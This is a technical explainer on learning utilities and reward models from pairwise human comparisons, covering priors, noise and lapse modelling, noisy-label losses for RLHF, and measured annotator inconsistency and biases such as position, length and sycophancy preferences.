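The basic loss has no counterpart to the prior term ½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f. If a network ranks every training pair correctly and always gives the winner a reward 1 higher than the loser's, the average loss is 0.31. Doubling all the rewards reduces it to 0.13, and doubling them again reduces it to 0.02, although the ranking hasn't changed. So training can inflate the rewards without limit, as maximum likelihood does for a chair that always wins. A large network can also memorise mistaken answers.

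Several features of training replace the prior. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model, which already represents similar texts in similar ways, so raising the reward of one response tends to raise the rewards of similar responses, much as K does for neighbouring temperatures. Developers also limit the number of passes through the data, or stop training when the loss on held-out comparisons stops falling.

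Many researchers add *weight decay*, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. This is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on the weights, and in a model that is linear in its weights it implies a Gaussian-process prior on the reward. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that a Gaussian process can also be seen as a neural network with one hidden layer of infinitely many units. Christiano and colleagues adjusted their weight penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They also trained several networks on different random resamples of the answers and averaged the normalised rewards.

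Even with these measures, a neural network lacks some advantages of the Gaussian-process method. The loss is convex in the rewards but not in the network's weights, so two training runs can produce networks that fit the comparisons equally well but disagree about options unlike any in the data. A single network also gives no measure of how uncertain its rewards are. Averaging the rewards of several networks makes the result depend less on the training run, and the spread of those rewards gives a rough idea of the uncertainty.

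### Reading off the best option

Given a posterior, analysts usually choose the option with the highest posterior mean, which Benavoli and Azzimonti call the highest expected utility. The regret of choosing x is u(x*) − u(x), where x* is the true maximiser. Since u(x*) does not depend on x, the expected regret is lowest where the expected value of u(x) is highest. This is true even if the posterior is skewed, but the Laplace method gives the posterior's peak, which can then differ from the mean.

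The analyst also has to decide which options are eligible to be chosen. With the single answer preferring 20° to 24°, the fitted curve peaks at 19.6°, an untried temperature. The peak is slightly below 20° because a small move away from 24° weakens the loser's negative effect on the curve more than it weakens the winner's positive effect. The extrapolation is harmless here, with a regret of 0.02.

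Takeno and colleagues describe two more cautious rules for naming the current best option during a search. One takes the highest posterior mean among the options already tried, which is 20° in the room example. The other keeps the winner so far. This second rule needs no fitted utility, but a single wrong answer can displace the best option. If 22° challenges 20°, it wins by mistake 31% of the time. The posterior mean uses every answer about 20° and its neighbours, so one wrong answer has less effect once other evidence favours 20°.

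How far the peak moves beyond the tried options depends on the prior. If κ is 1/16, so that similarity extends twice as far, the same answer about 20° and 24° puts the peak at 17.8°, with a regret of 0.6. The analyst can't tell from one answer which κ is right, but with more answers can choose the values of κ and σ that together make all the answers most probable.

The prior also determines the estimated utility of options far from any comparison. There the posterior mean returns to the prior's average of zero, which can mislead. Suppose the person has compared only two bad settings, 26° and 30°, and prefers 26°. Comparisons don't fix the zero of the scale, so the fit puts 26° above zero and 30° below it, while 20° stays near zero because it is far from both. The fitted peak is therefore at 25.6°, with a regret of 3.9. One more answer preferring 20° to 26° would move the peak to about 20°.

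With enough nearby comparisons, the prior allows good predictions about pairs that were not compared. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated a person whose utility for room temperature has three peaks, one for each of three activities at home. They generated 19 comparisons, none of which involved 18°, and asked whether the person would prefer 20° to 18°. The posterior was inconclusive. With 40 comparisons, still without that pair, it correctly gave a probability close to 1 that the person would prefer 20°. They repeated the exercise with noisy answers, so that two of the first 19 were wrong. The result was again inconclusive after 19 answers and almost certain after 40.

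A Gaussian process also shows where the comparisons provide little information, because its variance there returns to the prior value. A single neural reward model has no such measure of uncertainty. Its reward for an unfamiliar option can be high or low depending on how the network extrapolates, so the option with the highest reward may be one about which the comparisons contain almost no information.

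## How is the noise modelled and tuned, and does a wrong setting move the optimum?

The fits described so far took the noise level σ as given. In practice nobody knows σ in advance, and a single value may describe people's mistakes poorly. A wrong σ does not change the learned maximiser if the utility scale can adjust freely to compensate, but it can move the maximiser if a prior, a penalty or a fixed unit prevents that adjustment.

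### Why a wrong σ is often harmless

Suppose the analyst in the room example knows that the utility has the form −c(x − m)², but doesn't know the steepness c or the peak m. The person compares 20° with 18°, and 20° with 23°, so many times that the frequencies of her answers match the true probabilities. She chooses 20° in 69% of the comparisons with 18° and 87% of the comparisons with 23°.

If the analyst correctly sets √2σ to 1, the two utility gaps are 0.5 and 1.125. The only curve with those gaps has c = ⅛ and a peak at 20°. If the analyst wrongly sets √2σ to 2, both gaps double. The curve that fits them has c = ¼ but still peaks at 20°.

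The same holds for any model that can multiply all its utilities by a constant. Only the ratio of utility to noise matters, so doubling σ doubles the best-fitting utilities, and the same option still has the highest utility. Meta can therefore fix σ at 1 in BoTorch and estimate the scale of the utility from the data.

The argument fails when something else fixes the unit of utility. Suppose the analyst is certain that c = ⅛ and uses only the comparison of 18° with 20°. With √2σ set to 2, the fit requires a utility gap of 1 between them, which it can reach only by shifting the whole curve to the right. This puts the learned peak at 21°, with a regret of 0.125.

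A hand-written reward function can fix the unit in the same way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a designer's reward function and trains a neural network on comparisons to add corrections to it. Suppose the designer's reward is in dollars and scores the worse of two behaviours 2 higher, while people prefer the other one 75% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model with s = 1, the network has to shift the gap by 3.1 to fit their answers. If the same reward is in cents, the gap starts at 200 and the network has to shift it by 201.1. The loss also penalises some of the corrections to keep them small. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues weaken these penalties over successive rounds, so that the network can eventually override a badly wrong reward.

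### How a prior gives σ an effect

With a Gaussian-process prior, the analyst minimises the function S, which adds a penalty on large utilities to the misfit of the answers. Dividing all the utilities by σ shows what σ does there. If g = f/σ, then

S = −[ln Φ(z₁) + … + ln Φ(z_m)] + ½ σ² gᵀΣ⁻¹g,

where each z now depends only on g. The noise level has disappeared from the first part and become a weight on the prior. Doubling σ has the same effect on g as making the prior's penalty four times as strong.

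*DT-PBO* (2025) makes the same point about a decision tree, which it uses in place of the Gaussian process. The tree sorts options into groups and gives each group one utility with an independent Gaussian prior. Apart from their overall scale, the fitted utilities depend only on the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance, so the analyst has one number to set instead of two.

This ratio can determine which option ranks first. Suppose a person compares each of two new chairs, D and E, with a reference chair whose utility is fixed at zero. D beats the reference 3 times out of 3, and E beats it 16 times out of 20. Each new chair's utility has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the fitted probability that each new chair would beat the reference again.

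| Assumed √2σ | Chair D (3 of 3) | Chair E (16 of 20) | Learned maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 79% | D |
| 1 | 83% | 78% | D |
| 1.41 | 74% | 76% | E |
| 2 | 66% | 73% | E |

With a small σ, the model treats D's three wins as almost certainly genuine. A large σ makes luck a more plausible explanation, so D's estimate stays close to the prior mean, while E's moves toward it less because E has a longer record. The chosen chair changes between √2σ = 1 and √2σ = 1.41, the conventions of Simpson and Gurevych and of BoTorch. An analyst who copied the noise setting from one program and the prior from another could therefore get a different chair. BoTorch avoids this problem by fitting the prior variance to the data.

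The prior has the most influence when some options have far fewer comparisons than others, which is normal in preferential Bayesian optimisation. *DT-PBO* reports that small changes in the ratio made little difference to its results and that the method was robust to noise in the answers. The chair example is consistent with the first finding, since changing the ratio alters the choice only near the switching point.

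### A KL penalty has the same effect

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to stop the system from moving too far from its starting behaviour. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the system's output distribution has moved. The best distribution under this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

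(starting probability) × e^(reward/β).

Suppose a system initially gives response A 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time, and B's fitted reward is higher by 1. With β = 0.5, training raises B to 45%, so A remains more common. If the developers had assumed twice as much noise when they fitted the reward model, B's lead would be 2, and training would raise B to 86%. Both fitted rewards rank B above A, but the assumed noise changes which response the trained system gives more often.

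Doubling the rewards is equivalent to halving β. Developers who choose β by checking the trained system's behaviour will therefore correct for a wrong noise scale without noticing, but those who copy β from another project may not. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the rewards, so their scale doesn't affect it.

### Estimating σ from the answers

Chu and Ghahramani choose σ and the settings of the prior by maximising the *evidence*, which is the probability of all the recorded answers, averaged over every utility function the prior allows. Under the Laplace approximation,

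evidence ≈ e^(−S_min) / √det(I + ΣΛ).

S_min is the lowest value of S, Λ is the curvature, at that minimum, of the part of S that comes from the answers, and I is the identity matrix. A better fit makes the numerator larger. The denominator is larger when the prior allows many different curves, which penalizes a model that could have fitted almost any set of answers.

The evidence contains information about the noise only if the answers are connected. If every question compares two new options, unrelated to all the others, the model gives each option a 50% chance of winning before each answer, whatever σ is, so the evidence is the same for every σ. A smooth prior connects the questions. If a person prefers 20° to 21° but then prefers 21.1° to 20.1°, a smooth utility can hardly explain both answers without noise, so a larger σ becomes more plausible. A very wiggly utility could explain them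 without noise, so an error in the assumed smoothness can lead to an error in σ.

Asking the same question twice is a more direct way to estimate the noise. Suppose the utility gaps in a study follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of ρ times √2σ. If the errors on the two occasions are independent, the probability that the two answers agree is

½ + arcsin(ρ²/(1 + ρ²))/π.

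The agreement rate is 50% when the noise is much larger than the gaps, 67% when ρ = 1 and 86% when ρ = 3. The 68.0% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* corresponds to a ρ of about 1.07 and implies that 24% of the answers were wrong. This is higher than the earlier estimate of one in five because, when gaps vary in size, the same agreement rate implies a higher average error rate.

That study's 75 repeated questions don't determine σ very precisely. A 95% confidence interval for the agreement runs from about 57% to 79%, which puts ρ between 0.55 and 1.9. For the chairs, ρ is 1 divided by the assumed √2σ, so this range includes some values that favour D and others that favour E. Repeating questions also doesn't reveal any error that the person carries from one occasion to the next. Such errors make the answers agree, so the analyst underestimates σ.

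### Allowing for slips

People sometimes press the wrong button or misread a question, however unequal the options are. The usual way to allow for this is a *lapse rate* ε, the probability that the recorded answer is the reverse of the one the formula would have produced. The probability of preferring x becomes

P = ε + (1 − 2ε)Φ(z),

which always stays between ε and 1 − ε. The pull of an answer on the fitted gap, φ(z)/Φ(z) in the pure probit, becomes

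(1 − 2ε)φ(z) / (ε + (1 − 2ε)Φ(z)).

| Recorded answer | Pure probit | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a fitted gap of 2 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Concerns a tie | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Contradicts a gap of 1 | 1.53 | 1.43 | 0.85 |
| Contradicts a gap of 2 | 2.37 | 1.64 | 0.37 |
| Contradicts a gap of 3 | 3.28 | 0.38 | 0.035 |
| Contradicts a gap of 5 | 5.19 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

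With a lapse rate of ε = 0.1, an answer that contradicts a utility gap of 3 has about a hundredth of the influence on the fit that it had under the pure probit, because a lapse is now a more likely explanation than a wrong utility. Even ε = 0.01 removes most of the influence. The accidental preference for 28° over 20° moved the fitted peak to 20.8° under the pure probit, but the peak stays at 20° with either lapse rate.

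Christiano and colleagues included such a term in their reward model. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which corresponds to ε = 0.05 because half of the random answers are right by chance.

The lapse rate makes S harder to minimise. As the fit contradicts an answer more strongly, that answer's influence now rises to a maximum and then fades, so S can lose its convexity and have several minima. A program that starts from a poor guess may settle on a fit that treats correct answers as slips.

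Leaving out the lapse rate can move the maximiser even without a prior, because lapses distort large utility gaps more than small ones. In the earlier example, the analyst fits −c(x − m)² to two pairs. Now 10% of the answers are lapses, but the analyst uses the pure probit. If the pairs are 18° against 20° and 20° against 23°, the learned peak is 20.04° and the regret is negligible. If the second pair is instead 20° against 26°, the true gap is 4.5, but the person answers correctly only 90% of the time, which the probit converts to a gap of 1.28. The fitted curve is then too flat on the warm side, which moves the learned peak to 20.9°, with a regret of 0.11.

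Assuming too high a lapse rate also distorts the gaps. If nobody lapses but the analyst assumes ε = 0.1, a true gap of 0.5 is estimated as 0.64 and a gap of 1 as 1.45. With the pairs 18° against 20° and 20° against 23°, the learned peak is 19.9° and the regret is only 0.002. The analyst can estimate the lapse rate by including questions with obvious answers, such as 20° against 30°, and measuring the share answered wrongly. With 200 of these questions and a true rate of 10%, the standard error is about two percentage points.

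### Constant errors against probit errors

In *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022), Lin, Astudillo and colleagues tested both kinds of error in simulations. Their method helps someone choose a design that has several outcomes, such as a car with several measures of crash safety. It alternates between asking the person to compare outcomes and running new experiments. In pilot studies with data scientists and engineers at Meta, they had seen an error rate of about 10%, so their simulated people picked the worse option 10% of the time, regardless of the utility gap between the options. They still fitted a model with a pure probit likelihood.

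In one experiment, the simulated person answered 25 questions in each of three rounds, and the researchers repeated every run 30 times. They compared several rules for choosing the questions. Their own rule, EUBO, asks about the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. The two versions of EUBO that accounted for which outcomes were achievable consistently found better designs than the other rules did, and only optimisation with the true utility known did better.

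The researchers then replaced the constant errors with probit errors on four test problems. For each problem they chose σ so that the simulated person would be wrong 10% of the time on average when comparing designs from the top tenth. The same two versions of EUBO again did as well as or better than the alternatives.

These results show that EUBO's advantage doesn't depend on which of the two kinds of error people make. But we can't tell from them how much utility was lost by using the wrong likelihood, because every rule used the same probit likelihood with no lapse rate.

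The second experiment also shows why an error rate is a poor substitute for σ. On one problem, the same σ produced wrong answers to 8.0% of the questions selected by one rule and 20.1% of those selected by a version of EUBO. A rule that concentrates on good options selects closer pairs, which are harder to judge. An analyst therefore can't convert a 10% error rate from one study into a noise level for another without knowing the utility gaps between the paired options in both.

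Lin and colleagues also give a reason EUBO tolerates noise. They derived the rule for people who never make mistakes, then proved that noise lowers the value of the question it chooses by at most 0.43σ compared with the best question under perfect answers. The loss is limited because most mistakes are small.

### Letting people answer "no difference"

Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, combine probit noise with a just noticeable difference γ, much as Cattelan did for the Vienna students. The threshold applies to the perceived gap, so the probabilities are

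- P(x preferred) = Φ((u(x) − u(y) − γ) / √2σ),
- P(y preferred) = Φ((u(y) − u(x) − γ) / √2σ),
- P(no difference) = the remainder.

In the room example with √2σ = 1 and γ = 0.3, the person comparing 20° with 21° would choose 20° in 43% of comparisons, choose 21° in 34% and report no difference in 23%. If she compared 20° with 24°, she would report no difference in only 3%. A "no difference" answer moves the fitted utility gap towards zero, which is information that a forced choice would lose. These answers still don't determine the unit of utility, because multiplying u, σ and γ by the same number leaves all three probabilities unchanged.

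Erarslan and colleagues tested the method on seven standard mathematical functions, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The program proposed a new option in each round, and a simulated person with a threshold of γ = 0.04 compared it with the previous one. At that threshold, between 10% and 34% of random pairs would produce a "no difference" answer, depending on the function. The table shows the regret after 30 rounds, averaged over 30 runs. The last two columns show results for the learned threshold when the model's σ was set too low and too high.

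| Function | γ fixed at 0 | γ learned | γ learned, σ at ¼ | γ learned, σ at 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Six-Hump | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Bohachevsky | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Levy13 | 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Bukin6 | 0.155 | 0.115 | 0.131 | 0.119 |
| Cross-in-Tray | 0.177 | 0.150 | 0.143 | 0.146 |
| Ackley | 0.163 | 0.093 | 0.113 | 0.115 |

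Learning the threshold reduced regret on every function, and the reduction was statistically significant on all but Cross-in-Tray. The comparison somewhat favours the learned threshold, because methods limited to two answers were given one at random whenever the simulated person felt no difference. Part of the gain therefore comes from collecting "no difference" as a third answer, and part from modelling it. When the simulated person had no threshold, EUBO had the lowest regret, so learning a threshold is worthwhile only if people find some pairs indistinguishable.

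Changing σ by a factor of four in either direction made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the learned threshold partly adapts to the wrong σ. Another likely reason is that the prior was weak in all three tests. They fixed the prior variance at 10 and σ at 0.04, so the prior's standard deviation was 79 times the noise on each option, and still about 20 times the noise when σ was four times too large. The choice between the chairs, by contrast, switched when the noise was about as large as the prior's standard deviation. The experiment supports using a rough value of σ with a weak prior, but it doesn't test noise that large relative to the prior, where σ matters most.

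The method also worked in a food laboratory, where three operators used it to tune a machine that makes a plant-based meat substitute. Each operator answered "no difference" in two to four comparisons. The learned thresholds were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05, or 0.5 to 1.25 times the assumed σ. All three were satisfied with the recommended settings, and none found settings they liked better in one to four further attempts.

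### Noise that varies between options

A chemist who specialises in sugars may compare two sugars easily and struggle with two alcohols. Sinaga, Martinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Heteroscedastic Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Informative Noise Distributions*, give each option its own noise level to represent this. The person first names some *anchors*, which are options they can judge reliably. The noise variance of an option x is then

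σ²(x) = a·e^(−p(x)),

where p(x) is the estimated density of anchors around x and a sets the overall noise. With a = 1, an option where the density is 2 has a noise variance of 0.14, and an option far from every anchor has a variance of 1. In the probit formula, √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) replaces √2σ.

Rescaling the utility can correct an error in a, which affects every comparison equally, but not an error in the relative noise of different options. The number of anchors needed grows quickly with the number of features. For a smooth density, reducing the theoretical bound on the squared error of the estimated variance to a tenth takes 18 times as many anchors if options have one feature and 100 times as many if they have four.

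Sinaga and colleagues tested the model on three mathematical functions with 30 random starts each. Their program also subtracted a penalty for noise when choosing what to ask about next. One function had two equally high peaks, and the simulated person was reliable only near one of them. Methods with and without the noise model quickly found a peak, but those with it favoured the one where the person was reliable. On the other two functions, the methods with the noise model asked about less noisy options and found a best value about as good as the standard methods did.

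The evidence that penalising noise leads to a better maximiser is therefore weak. The clearest gains came on a measure that itself subtracts a penalty for noise. The two-peak test also favoured the method, because the researchers drew the anchors from the same distribution that determined the noise. Penalising noise also changes the goal. If the best molecule is an alcohol, a program that avoids alcohols because the chemist finds them hard to compare may never find it.

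### Losses for noisy labels in reward models

Developers of neural reward models can allow for wrong answers by changing the training loss. The ordinary loss is −ln P, where P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the model assigns to the recorded answer. The main alternatives assume that a fraction ε of the answers were reversed at random.

*Label smoothing* replaces the ordinary loss with

−(1 − ε) ln P − ε ln(1 − P).

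For a pair with a single answer, the smoothed loss is lowest at P = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 and s = 1, the fitted reward gap stops growing at 2.2, whereas the ordinary loss lets it grow without limit.

A *noise-corrected loss* tries to recover what the model would have learned from clean answers. One version puts the lapse formula inside the logarithm, giving −ln(ε + (1 − 2ε)P). Another version subtracts the expected effect of the reversed answers:

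[−(1 − ε) ln P + ε ln(1 − P)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random reversals, this loss equals the ordinary loss on clean answers. But for a pair with only one answer, it falls without limit as P approaches 1, so a large network can keep lowering it by increasing the reward gap.

A *symmetric loss* is one whose values for an answer and its reverse add up to a constant. The simplest is 1 − P. If a fraction ε of the answers are reversed, the average loss becomes (1 − 2ε) times the clean loss, plus a constant. If ε is below one half and the same for every pair, the best-fitting model is the same as with clean answers, and developers don't need to know ε.

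Suppose people truly prefer one response to another 90% of the time, but random errors reverse 10% of the records, so the recorded share is 82%. The table shows the result of fitting each loss to many such records with ε = 0.1. The last column shows the pull of one answer that contradicts a fitted gap of 5.

| Loss | Learned probability | Learned gap (s = 1) | Pull of the contradicting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
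| Ordinary | 82% | 1.5 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing | 76% | 1.1 | 0.89 |
| Corrected inside the logarithm | 90% | 2.2 | 0.05 |
| Corrected by subtraction | 90% | 2.2 | 1.12 |
| Symmetric (1 − P) | 100% | unlimited | 0.007 |

Label smoothing moves the estimate further from the truth because it adds artificial noise to answers that are already noisy. It also barely reduces the influence of a mistaken answer, so its benefit is in controlling overconfidence. Both corrections recover the true gap, but only the one inside the logarithm reduces the influence of an isolated mistake. Such a mistake has almost no influence under the symmetric loss, but a model trained with this loss learns only which response is better, not by how much. This is enough for best-of-N sampling if the model ranks every response correctly. Training with a KL penalty also requires the size of the gaps, because they determine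 how far the system moves.

All five losses rank the right response first in this example. The choice of loss matters more when one network has to fit many pairs at once, because distorted gaps can move the peak, as the lapses did in the room example.

None of these losses helps against systematic error. Suppose people would prefer the longer of two responses 40% of the time on its merits, but a bias towards length raises the recorded share to 60%. The model learns a 60% probability that the longer response is preferred under the ordinary loss, and 58% under label smoothing. It learns 62.5% under both corrected losses, because they adjust for random reversals that would have hidden part of a genuine preference for the longer response. Under the symmetric loss, the learned probability goes to 100%.

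## What mistakes do people make when they compare two options?

Most of the error rates so far came from invented examples or simulations. In measurements on people, random error affected roughly one answer in six to one in three, depending on the task. Systematic errors look smaller, but they are hard to separate from real differences in quality.

### How often do people contradict themselves and each other?

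Asking the same person the same question twice is the most direct way to measure random error, but few datasets allow it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people rarely judge the same output twice in the most widely used datasets of feedback on language models. The best recent figure for comparisons is the 68.0% from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where ten people judged pairs of chatbot responses again after three days.

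Ghafouri and colleagues searched for repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers on a scale up to 100. They found 683 cases in which one person rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (19.9%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attribute this inconsistency to people having no real opinion about a greeting and giving a number only because the task requires one.

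Ratings also vary when people drift in their use of the scale, so the 19.9% is not an error rate for comparisons. Someone with no opinion about two options has a utility gap of zero between them, and the probit model already predicts that they will choose each option half the time. That prediction fails when an irrelevant factor, rather than chance, decides the choice.

Agreement between people is easier to measure. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts picked the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher for law and regulation (a kappa of 0.503, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than for the arts (0.348).

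Research proposals are harder to judge. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), annotators chose between proposals by language models, and their agreement was only 0.238 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale. If each side wins about half the time, that corresponds to 62% agreement. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people judge pairs from HH-RLHF, an older public dataset of chatbot comparisons, and they matched the recorded choice 56.1% of the time. The dataset's own figure for agreement between researchers and annotators was 63%.

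The last column of the table shows the error rate calculated from each agreement rate, with the formula that earlier gave one wrong answer in five for 68.0% agreement.

| Source | Whose answers | Agreement | Implied wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, "much better" | Same person, three days apart | 73.9% | 15% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, "slightly better" | Same person, three days apart | 58.6% | 29% |
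| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Two experts | 71.4% | 17% |
| *What Proves You Wrong* | Two annotators | about 62% | 26% |
| Wu | New participant and old label | 56.1% | 33% |

When the answers come from different people, the last column also counts differences in taste as errors.

The researchers who measured the 71.4% treat it as a practical ceiling for any model trained on their data. But if each expert is wrong 17% of the time, a perfect model would agree with a single expert 83% of the time, because they would disagree only when the expert was wrong. It would agree with the majority of three experts 92% of the time. Their model reached 65.7%, so it may have more room to improve than they suggest.

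Asking people to explain their choices doesn't reliably expose mistakes. On four trials each, Wu's website showed 50 participants the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four. Their justifications were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write. The page showed only one response at a time, and participants had little reason to distrust it, so the experiment is better evidence about memory and trust than about the original choice. But it does mean that a fluent justification is weak evidence that the recorded answer is right.

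### Do mistakes follow the probit curve?

In the repeated chatbot comparisons, "slightly better" verdicts flipped more often than "much better" ones, as the probit curve predicts. With only 75 answers, the difference could be due to chance (its 95% interval runs from about −7 to +37 percentage points). Even so, the researchers considered the "slightly better" verdicts too inconsistent to use for testing their reward model.

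Speech research also suggests that how well people agree depends on the pair they are comparing. In *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning*, Yasuda and Toda (2024) had online workers compare synthetic speech from 27 systems. Their program moved on from a pair once it had a clear winner and collected more answers on pairs that split listeners nearly evenly, so the number of answers per pair ranged from 30 to 663. In *What Proves You Wrong*, the annotators who agreed poorly about ordinary proposals still spotted 11 of 12 deliberately naive ones.

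It is less certain whether errors vanish when the utility gap is large. Under the probit model, mistakes on questions with an obvious answer are so rare that even a few would suggest people answer some fraction of questions carelessly, however large the gap (a lapse rate).

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) includes a check of this kind. Its annotators rated the similarity of two texts from 1 to 5. In 48 cases the texts were identical, and the annotators gave 46 of these a 5 and the other two a 4. Finding no serious errors in 48 attempts is compatible with a true rate of serious errors anywhere up to about 6%. However, similarity ratings are not preferences, and the one miss among 12 naive proposals is compatible with almost any error rate up to 38%.

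Published floors are probably also too low for an unscreened crowd. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists even among annotators who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently.

The 15% error rate for "much better" verdicts could come from a gap of about 1 with no careless answers, or from a much larger gap with a high floor. To tell which, researchers would need error rates at several known gaps, including very large ones, and none of these studies measured those rates. A probit curve with a floor of a few percent is a reasonable working assumption for screened annotators, but nobody has measured the whole curve for preferences between AI outputs.

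### Does expertise help?

Ou, Mayer and Butz (2023), in *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*, tested whether more experienced people get better results from preference-based optimisation. They analysed data from 60 participants, 20 for each of three tasks: summarising news articles, improving the colours of photos, and simplifying 3D models. In each round a participant ranked four versions, and a program based on EUBO proposed the next four. They split each task's participants into novice, intermediate and experienced thirds, based on self-rated skill, work experience and familiarity with the task.

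Novices did as well as experienced participants on every measure of the results except the surface quality of the 3D models, where experienced participants did slightly better. Experienced participants were also less satisfied with the outcome, and they went through more rounds on the photo task before stopping.

This is weaker evidence against expertise than it sounds. Each third had only six or seven people per task, and "experienced" meant only more experienced than the other participants. No participant in the photo or 3D task claimed to be an expert. In the text task, the quality measures didn't improve significantly from round to round for anyone, so they give little basis for judging whose answers steered the program better. The measures also compared each result with a reference or the original, and a participant could reasonably want something else.

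The study didn't count wrong answers, but some of its results are relevant to them. Novices put more 3D models in the "I don't know" box, and experienced participants declared more ties between photos. The fitted utilities were slightly higher for experienced participants (p = 0.042), which Ou and colleagues read as a sign of more consistent rankings. This is weak evidence, because fitted utilities measure consistency only indirectly, and the result was one of many tests and close to the usual 0.05 threshold. Expertise may reduce errors, especially where the differences are technical, but experts still contradict each other, as the 71.4% agreement on research reports shows.

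### The first option or the second

Position bias is the easiest to test because researchers can change the order without changing the options. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) has the best design among the human studies, a natural experiment on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. In August 2009, the site switched from listing equally scored answers from oldest to newest to listing them in random order. Users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it was listed first than when the order was random. The effect grew with the number of answers on the page, so it is probably weaker with only two options. An earlier analysis that pooled all the data found no significant effect.

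Side-by-side comparisons of chatbot answers show a small bias the other way. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators preferred the second response 5.1 percentage points more often than the first. The researchers suggest a recency effect but note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports a mild bias toward the response on the right of the screen.

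Showing each pair in both orders separates position bias from differences in quality. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes such a test for people, with 15 pairs per instruction and the same 15 reversed. A person who picks the same slot both times has contradicted herself, but that doesn't prove a position bias, since someone guessing at random would do it half the time. The evidence for a bias is picking one slot both times more often than the other. The machine judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) picked the first slot both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot both times in 4.2%.

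### Longer, surer or more agreeable answers

A bias toward longer answers is harder to test for because longer answers usually also contain more content. People chose the longer response in 60.2% of the comparisons in *PRIMEAPE*. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found that chosen responses were slightly longer on average, though most pairs differed little in length. People may have chosen some of the longer responses for their content, so the actual bias could be smaller than these figures suggest, or larger if the shorter responses were often better.

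*JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs of different intended quality, and the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the human comparisons. People picked the better output 66.9% of the time. Always choosing the longer output would have been right almost every time, so people were not following length alone. In a follow-up, 12 returning annotators made 300 judgements in which the weaker output was longer. According to the paper, even this doesn't isolate length, because the new version may contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may change its quality in other ways.

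The closest human evidence on confidence and agreement comes from *PRISM-X*, where people ranked chatbot responses and the researchers scored the responses for several traits. Sycophancy means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, and opinionatedness is the trait closest to confidence. An odds ratio of 1.18 means that one extra unit of a trait multiplies a response's odds of being ranked best by 1.18. The last column applies this to two otherwise equal responses.

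| Trait | Odds ratio | Chance that the response with one unit more wins |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 1.33 | 57% |
| Sycophantic | 1.18 | 54% |
| Opinionated | 1.07 | 52% |

All three effects were statistically significant, but they are associations, because the researchers didn't add or remove the traits while keeping everything else fixed. A specific answer may be more useful, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. A preference for sycophancy is a systematic error if the utility is supposed to measure good advice, but it is genuine if the aim is to please the user in the moment.

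### The familiar option

None of these studies tested whether people favour an option because they have seen it before. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closest, because one response in each pair drew on facts from the participant's own life. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred that response in 38.7% of comparisons and the impersonal one in 41.9%. When the system used personal facts as often as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Familiar facts therefore gave a response no general advantage, but participants had not seen the responses themselves before.

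The gap in the evidence matters for methods that compare each new option with the previous one, as Erarslan and colleagues did with the meat substitute. Their model leaves out presentation order and any carry-over from the previous tasting. If operators preferred the previous recipe because they had just tasted it, every new recipe would be at a disadvantage. A simple test would be to show people one randomly chosen option in advance and see whether they choose it more often.

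### Why close pairs are the most exposed

In the earlier example, a constant push of 0.2 (in units of √2σ) towards the option shown first changes the answer only when the perceived gap is smaller than the push. Gaps that small are common when two options are equally good and rare when one is far better.

| True gap | Better option wins when shown first | Better option wins when shown second | Answers that depend on the order |
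|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (either option) | 57.9% | 42.1% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | 61.8% | 14.0% |
| 1 | 88.5% | 78.8% | 9.7% |
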